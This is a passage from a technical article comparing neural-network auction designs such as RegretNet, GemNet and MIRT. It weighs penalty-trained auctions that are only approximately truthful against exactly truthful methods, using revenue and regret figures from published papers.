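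| 8 | 4 | 7.9996 | 8.0000 | +0.0004 | 0.0363 |

Jiang and colleagues' method gave a limit equal to the optimum, to four decimal places, in all seven cases. GemNet also matched the optimum in every case except the one with five bidders, where it was 0.001 below it.

The size of the violation does not predict the extra revenue well. In the first row, the penalty-trained auction earned 0.5% more than the optimum, an excess about seven times the reported violation. When the high value was 3.5, the violation was almost the same, but the auction earned 0.6% less than the optimum. An auction can gain revenue from violations and still earn less than the optimum because it was poorly trained.

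With eight bidders, the violation was four times as large as in the first row but made almost no difference to revenue. For each item, at least one of the eight bidders nearly always has a value of 4, so the optimal truthful auction already collects almost everything the items are worth, leaving little revenue for violations to add.

### Could tiny regret explain RegretNet's lead?

Dütting and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that regret explained RegretNet's revenue lead of 0.016 over earlier truthful auctions, because regret had added only about 0.004 with one bidder.

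Later results undermine this argument. When Ivanov and colleagues retrained RegretNet for one bidder, it exceeded the optimum by 0.023 with a regret of 0.0007, still below the limit of 0.001 that Dütting and colleagues reported. A regret of this size can therefore add more revenue than the whole lead of 0.016. The earlier excess of 0.004 came from one trained network and does not limit how much revenue such a small regret can add.

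But their conclusion that better auctions existed was right. GemNet later earned 0.878 with no regret, so a truthful auction can have the same lead. We still can't tell from revenue alone whether RegretNet reached 0.878 by finding an excellent auction or by finding a slightly worse one and overcharging truthful bidders.

Okada and Mikami's result allows a sharper test because it gives the best truthful revenue exactly, rather than a lower and an upper limit on it. When all four values are uniform between 91/15 and 106/15, that revenue is about 12.920. If a penalty-trained auction earned more than this, the whole excess would come from violations.

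### What would the seller actually collect?

The revenue reported for penalty-trained auctions is calculated as if every bidder told the truth. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* describes the usual test, which computes revenue from the bidders' true values and measures regret separately. The seller can expect this revenue if the auction is exactly truthful, but may collect less if bidders can gain by misreporting.

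Regret does not determine how far reported revenue exceeds what the seller would actually collect. Two auctions for one item, each with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, illustrate this. In a first-price auction, truthful bids would bring in 2/3, but in equilibrium each bidder bids half its value and the seller collects 1/3. If the winner instead pays half its own bid, truthful bids bring in 1/3, and the seller collects that amount because truthful bidding is an equilibrium. Expected regret is similar in the two auctions, at 1/6 and 1/8 per bidder, but assuming truthful bids overstates revenue only in the first-price auction.

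The seller's loss can also be much larger than the bidders' gain. In the earlier example of a price blurred over a window of width 0.06, the bidders' best misreports would gain them only 0.0006 on average but cost the seller 0.016. Most of the loss comes from missed sales. The bidder with the most to gain would win only half the time, so that bidder's expected payment would fall from 0.515 to about 0.243.

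The effect is harder to predict with several bidders, because real bidders usually have to guess their rivals' bids, and each one's best bid changes if others misreport. By the revelation principle, a BIC auction could also collect whatever the seller collects in a Bayesian equilibrium, so that revenue cannot exceed the best BIC revenue. That limit may be higher than 0.892, which applies only to DSIC auctions. A seller using RegretFormer might therefore collect more or less than the best DSIC auction, and finding out which would require a model of how the bidders behave.

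## When do designers still choose penalties, and is nearly truthful good enough?

Designers tend to choose penalties when an auction has a requirement that the exact methods don't cover, such as a limit on what bidders can afford. They don't need a theory of which auctions are truthful to use a penalty. They only have to compute each bidder's utility and search for misreports that raise it, and they can add another penalty for each new requirement. But in several of the applications below, an exact method would also have worked, at least in simple cases.

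### Private budgets

A private budget can make even VCG untruthful. Suppose a seller has two identical items. Bidder A values each at 5 but can spend only 5 in total, while B values each at 2 and has plenty of money. If VCG caps the value of any bundle at the bidder's budget, it treats A as valuing the pair at 5. The auction gives one item to each bidder and charges A 2, for a utility of 3. If A claims a budget of 10, it wins both items for 4, which it can afford. Its utility rises to 6.

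*Deep Learning for Revenue-Optimal Auctions with Budgets* (Feng, Narasimhan and Parkes, 2018) extended RegretNet to bidders with private budgets. At the time, nobody knew the best DSIC auction for two such bidders, even for one item. The paper treats any payment above a bidder's budget as infinitely bad for that bidder, so the search over misreports ignores those that lead to such a payment. The network never allocates more than exists, but it can violate truthfulness, individual rationality and the budget limits, and training penalises each kind of violation separately.

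With one item and one bidder whose value and budget are uniform between 0 and 1, the network's auction earned revenue of 0.196, compared with an optimum of 0.192. Regret was 0.002 to 0.003, and the average violations of individual rationality and the budget were 0.002 and 0.001. In a test with two unit-demand bidders and two items, measured regret rose by about the same amount each time the number of random misreports doubled, from 0.0018 with 100 misreports to 0.0029 with 1,600. Feng and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the auction was essentially truthful.

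For one bidder, a menu would have made truthfulness exact. The auction would pick the bidder's best option priced within the reported budget. Misreporting the budget would not help, because overstating it would add only options the bidder cannot pay for, and understating it would only remove options. With several bidders, the menus must also be compatible, and GemNet's repair does not cover bidders with budgets.

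### Fairness and quotas

In an advertising auction, the "items" are often people who will see an ad, and the law may forbid an employer from showing job ads mainly to men. Kuo, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *ProportionNet*, added a fairness rule to RegretNet. For any two users $j$ and $j'$ and any category $C$ of advertisers, the allocation should satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in C} |g_{ij} - g_{ij'}| \le d(j,j').$$

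If the limit $d$ is zero, the advertisers must reach both users with equal probability. The auction always satisfies feasibility and individual rationality, but training only penalises violations of fairness and truthfulness.

The fairness rule reduced revenue only slightly in these tests. With two bidders and two items, revenue fell from 0.865 without the rule to 0.830 with $d = 0$. With three bidders and four users, two of whom were worth an extra 1 to every advertiser, it fell by 1%. Average regret was at most 0.011 in all but one of the networks, a network with five bidders and six items whose regret was 0.190.

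A seller could guarantee both truthfulness and fairness by using an affine maximizer auction whose candidate allocations all satisfy the fairness rule. The auction always chooses one of these candidates, so the result is always fair. A penalty lets the seller search beyond affine maximizers, but it guarantees neither property.

Quotas are similar. A contract may promise every advertiser exactly $k$ slots, but with several bidders, RegretNet's softmax layers can only enforce an upper limit. *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching* (Curry, Lyi and colleagues, 2021) replaces these layers with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of a table until they have the required totals. The quotas hold to within a 1% tolerance and individual rationality holds exactly, but truthfulness is encouraged by a penalty rather than guaranteed.

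When one bidder must take exactly one of two items with uniform values, the best auction offers one item free and the other for 1/3, which earns 2/27, or about 0.074. The network earned 0.079 with a regret of 0.001. With two bidders, its regret was 0.003 to 0.004. An affine maximizer could be exactly truthful here too if it listed only allocations that meet the quotas.

### Joint bids by stores and brands

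*Joint Auction in the Online Advertising Market* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies ads that show a store together with a brand it sells. The store and the brand bid separately, and both pay if their pair wins a slot. Their network, JRegNet, takes the bids and the list of possible pairs as input. It enforces slot limits and individual rationality exactly, but only penalises violations of truthfulness during training.

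With three stores, five brands, three slots and uniform values, JRegNet earned 0.641, compared with 0.445 for VCG, and its reported regret was below 0.001. The researchers then used auction logs from the Chinese platform Meituan, with ten stores, ten brands and five slots. Because the logs use a different scale of values, the researchers reported the gain from misreporting as a share of the bidders' truthful utility.

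| Test period | VCG revenue | JRegNet, strict: revenue (gain) | JRegNet, loose: revenue (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6 | 40.7 (2.0%) | 43.3 (44.5%) |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.9 (1.5%) | 49.0 (40.2%) |
| 3 | 28.3 | 45.9 (1.5%) | 48.9 (86.8%) |

The looser version earned 6% to 7% more, but the gain from misreporting was more than 20 times as large. Its revenue is also calculated as if nobody misreports. The logs add another uncertainty because they record bids, not values. Meituan had been using a generalised second-price auction, and Zhang and colleagues note that advertisers in such auctions bid below their values in equilibrium.

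The designers don't use Myerson's auction because one store can belong to several pairs, which makes the bids of different pairs dependent. But each store or brand has only one private number, its value per click, so Myerson's method still works if these numbers are independent. The seller adds the virtual values of the store and the brand in each pair and ranks the pairs by the total.

For example, suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, so that a bid of $b$ has a virtual value of $2b - 1$. A store bidding 0.8 and a brand bidding 0.5 have a total virtual value of 0.6, so they beat a store and a brand that each bid 0.6, whose total is 0.4. The winning store pays 0.7 per click and the winning brand pays 0.4, which are the lowest bids at which each would still have won. This auction is exactly truthful and optimal. A penalty is easier to justify for the real logs, where the distribution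 is unknown and values may be correlated.

### Several objectives at once

*Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* uses penalties to learn auctions for airport slots, which airlines value in combinations. Its main network, CAGraph, can balance revenue against welfare and aim for a chosen level of fairness between airlines. Training encourages truthfulness and fairness but doesn't guarantee them. The allocation probabilities always stay within the supply limits, but this may not be enough to produce a real schedule.

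Suppose three airlines want slots 1 and 2, slots 2 and 3, and slots 1 and 3. Giving each airline its pair with probability 1/2 uses every slot exactly once on average. But any two of the pairs overlap, so only one airline can win at a time, and the three probabilities can add up to at most 1, not 1.5. The researchers therefore approximate the network's output with a lottery over valid schedules. The approximation was almost perfect in their airport test, but they warn that low regret before the approximation does not guarantee low regret after it.

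Reported regret in the synthetic tests was 0.001 to 0.014. For two additive bidders and two uniform items, CAGraph earned revenue of 1.111 with a regret of 0.008. Jiang and colleagues put the upper limit for truthful auctions at 0.892, so at least 19% of CAGraph's revenue comes from violations of truthfulness. The items are worth at most about 1.33 to the bidders on average, so after paying 1.111 the bidders keep at most 0.22 between them. A regret of 0.008 is therefore at least 3.6% of their combined utility from bidding truthfully.

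The airport test had four airlines and four slots at Washington National Airport, with values estimated from fares, seats and costs. When trained only for revenue, CAGraph earned \$391,000, compared with \$139,000 for VCG, but its welfare was 49% lower. Training it on a mixed objective, with a one-quarter weight on revenue, achieved 92% of the revenue gain and kept 78% of VCG's welfare.

Requiring more equal utilities reduced revenue by only 4.3%, but the airlines gained almost nothing from it. With the strictest fairness target, they paid \$379,054 for slots worth \$379,313 to them, which left \$259 to share. A first-price auction would also appear to collect the full value if every bidder told the truth, so results like this need an especially thorough search for misreports.

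The highest revenue in the airport test, \$536,000, came from redrawing the lottery until at least one airline won. Redrawing changes the airlines' chances of winning and their payments, and the researchers did not establish the regret of the resulting auction.

### An exactly truthful auction for ads in a feed

Ads in a social media feed are hard to auction because the posts around an ad affect how many people click on it. An ad for outdoor equipment may do well below a friend's hiking post. If a higher bid moves the ad up and away from that post, the advertiser may get fewer clicks. This breaks the rule that a higher bid must never reduce what a bidder with a single private value receives.

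Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues (2026), in *MIRT*, solve this without a penalty:

1. A transformer proposes a list of complete feeds, using information about the user, ads and posts, but not the bids.
2. The auction picks the feed with the highest total value to advertisers and users according to the bids.
3. The winners pay VCG prices calculated over the list.

This is an affine maximizer auction with equal weights, in which the value of the posts acts as the boost. Finding a good list is hard because 10 ads and 18 posts can fill a feed of 24 positions, six of them ads, in more than $10^{26}$ ways. Training rewards the transformer for the value of the best feed on its list, averaged over eight random sets of bids, so the list has to work for many bids.

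With 256 candidates, MIRT achieved a total value of 32.5 in synthetic tests, compared with 31.1 for each of two penalty-trained systems, CGA and NGA. When the penalty was weak, advertisers in CGA and NGA could raise their utility by 10% to 16% by misreporting. With that weak penalty, CGA appeared to collect 4.93 in payments, compared with 2.64 for MIRT. When Elahi and colleagues made the penalty 1,000 times as strong, CGA's payments fell to 3.26.

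The comparison slightly favours MIRT, since its network had about seven times as many weights as those of its rivals. The proof of truthfulness also assumes the platform knows how often users would click on each ad in each feed. If the platform's predictions are wrong, the feed it picks may not be the best one for a truthful advertiser.

### The case for accepting small violations

Expected regret, if measured correctly, is the most a bidder could gain on average from any strategy against truthful rivals. Real bidders gain less, because they usually don't see the rival bids first. A very small gain is also hard to find by trial and error. Suppose a bidder's utility varies between auctions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a different bidding rule would raise it by 0.001 on average. The bidder would have to try each rule in about 320,000 auctions before the difference was twice its standard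 error. A company bidding for radio spectrum will never bid in that many auctions, but a large advertiser might.

Penalties also let researchers explore auctions that they can't yet describe mathematically. Curry and colleagues saw learned auctions partly as a tool for advancing theory, and in 2021 thought it very unlikely that anyone would deploy them directly in the near future. Small violations of truthfulness matter little if a theorist later replaces the network with an exact formula. But networks that are exactly truthful can help theorists too. RochetNet led Dütting and colleagues to the optimal auction for values spread over a triangle.

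The third argument is that exact truthfulness reduces revenue or limits the size of the auction. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* proposes that regulators accept a "regret budget" in return for more revenue or welfare. Results for standard auctions do not clearly support this trade. With three bidders and ten items, the exactly truthful AMenuNet earned 5.590, the same as RegretNet with a regret budget of 0.001. RegretFormer earned 6.121, but You and colleagues found that its regret was 0.366. The argument is stronger where no exact method for several bidders is available, as with private budgets.

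### The case against

Average regret can be low even when some bidders could gain a lot by misreporting their values. One ProportionNet auction, with five bidders and five items, had an average regret of 0.003 but a standard deviation of 0.045. At least one test profile must have had a regret above 0.5, because otherwise the standard deviation could not have been much above 0.04. This auction earned 3.67, compared with 3.36 for Myerson's rule applied to each item. Kuo and colleagues noted that its regret was high.

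A bidder with a copy of the network can also automate the search for misreports, using the same gradient ascent as an auditor. The bidder's task is easier because it needs only one profitable misreport for its own values, while the auditor has to find the best misreport for thousands of value profiles. Keeping the network secret makes the bidder's search harder, but prevents honest bidders from checking the auction.

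Such checks are much easier with a menu. A bidder can compare the options and confirm that it received the best one, although it must still trust that its own bid did not affect the menu. With a penalty-trained auction, the bidder would have to search for a better bid, and failing to find one would not prove that none exists. A bidder with unusual values can also infer almost nothing about its own regret from a promise about average regret.

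### Do bidders learn to exploit the gaps?

The regret tests above measure how much one bidder could gain while its rivals remain truthful. They do not measure what bidders would learn to do over many auctions, or what the seller would then earn. The generalised second-price auction offers only indirect evidence of this, because the gains from misreporting there are much larger. In the Meituan tests, the best misreports would have roughly doubled bidders' utility in that auction, which gives advertisers a strong reason to learn to bid below their values. They may not bother for a gain of 1% or 2%.

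A direct test would let learning bidders compete repeatedly in a trained auction and compare the seller's revenue with the revenue from truthful bids. It should also cover retraining, because if bidders offer less than their true values and the seller trains the next network on those bids as if they were truthful, the new auction may set prices too low.

### The methods compared

In the table, "supply" means that the auction never allocates more of an item than exists, and "IR" stands for individual rationality.

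| Method | Exact | Penalised in training | Bidders | Largest test described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RochetNet | Truthfulness, IR, supply | Nothing | One, additive or unit-demand | 10 items |
| BundleFlow | Truthfulness, IR, supply | Nothing | One, with values for bundles | 150 items |
| AMenuNet | Truthfulness, IR, supply | Nothing | Several, additive | 3 bidders, 10 items |
| CA-AMA | Truthfulness, supply; IR with opt-out | Bidders' losses | Several, with correlated values | 3 bidders, 10 items |
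| GemNet | Truthfulness, IR; supply after repair | Over-allocation | Several, additive or unit-demand | 3 bidders, 5 items |
| TEDI | Truthfulness (to numerical error), IR | Nothing | Several, for goods the seller can copy | 3 bidders, 30 goods |
| MIRT | Truthfulness if click rates are known, IR, valid feeds | Nothing | Advertisers with one value per click | 18 ads, 36 posts |
| RegretNet | IR, supply | Regret | Several, additive or unit-demand; bundles if few items | 5 bidders, 10 items |
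| RegretNet with budgets | Supply | Regret, bidders' losses, overspending | Several, with private budgets | 2 bidders, 4 identical items |
| ProportionNet | IR, supply | Regret, unfairness between items | Several, additive or unit-demand | 5 bidders, 6 items |
| Sinkhorn network | IR; quotas to within 1% | Regret | Several, with fixed quotas | 2 bidders, 15 items |
| JRegNet | IR, slot limits | Regret | Stores and brands in pairs | 10 stores, 10 brands, 5 slots |
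| CAGraph | Supply, in probabilities only | Regret, unfairness between bidders | Several, with values for bundles | 2 bidders, 5 items; 4 airlines, 4 slots |
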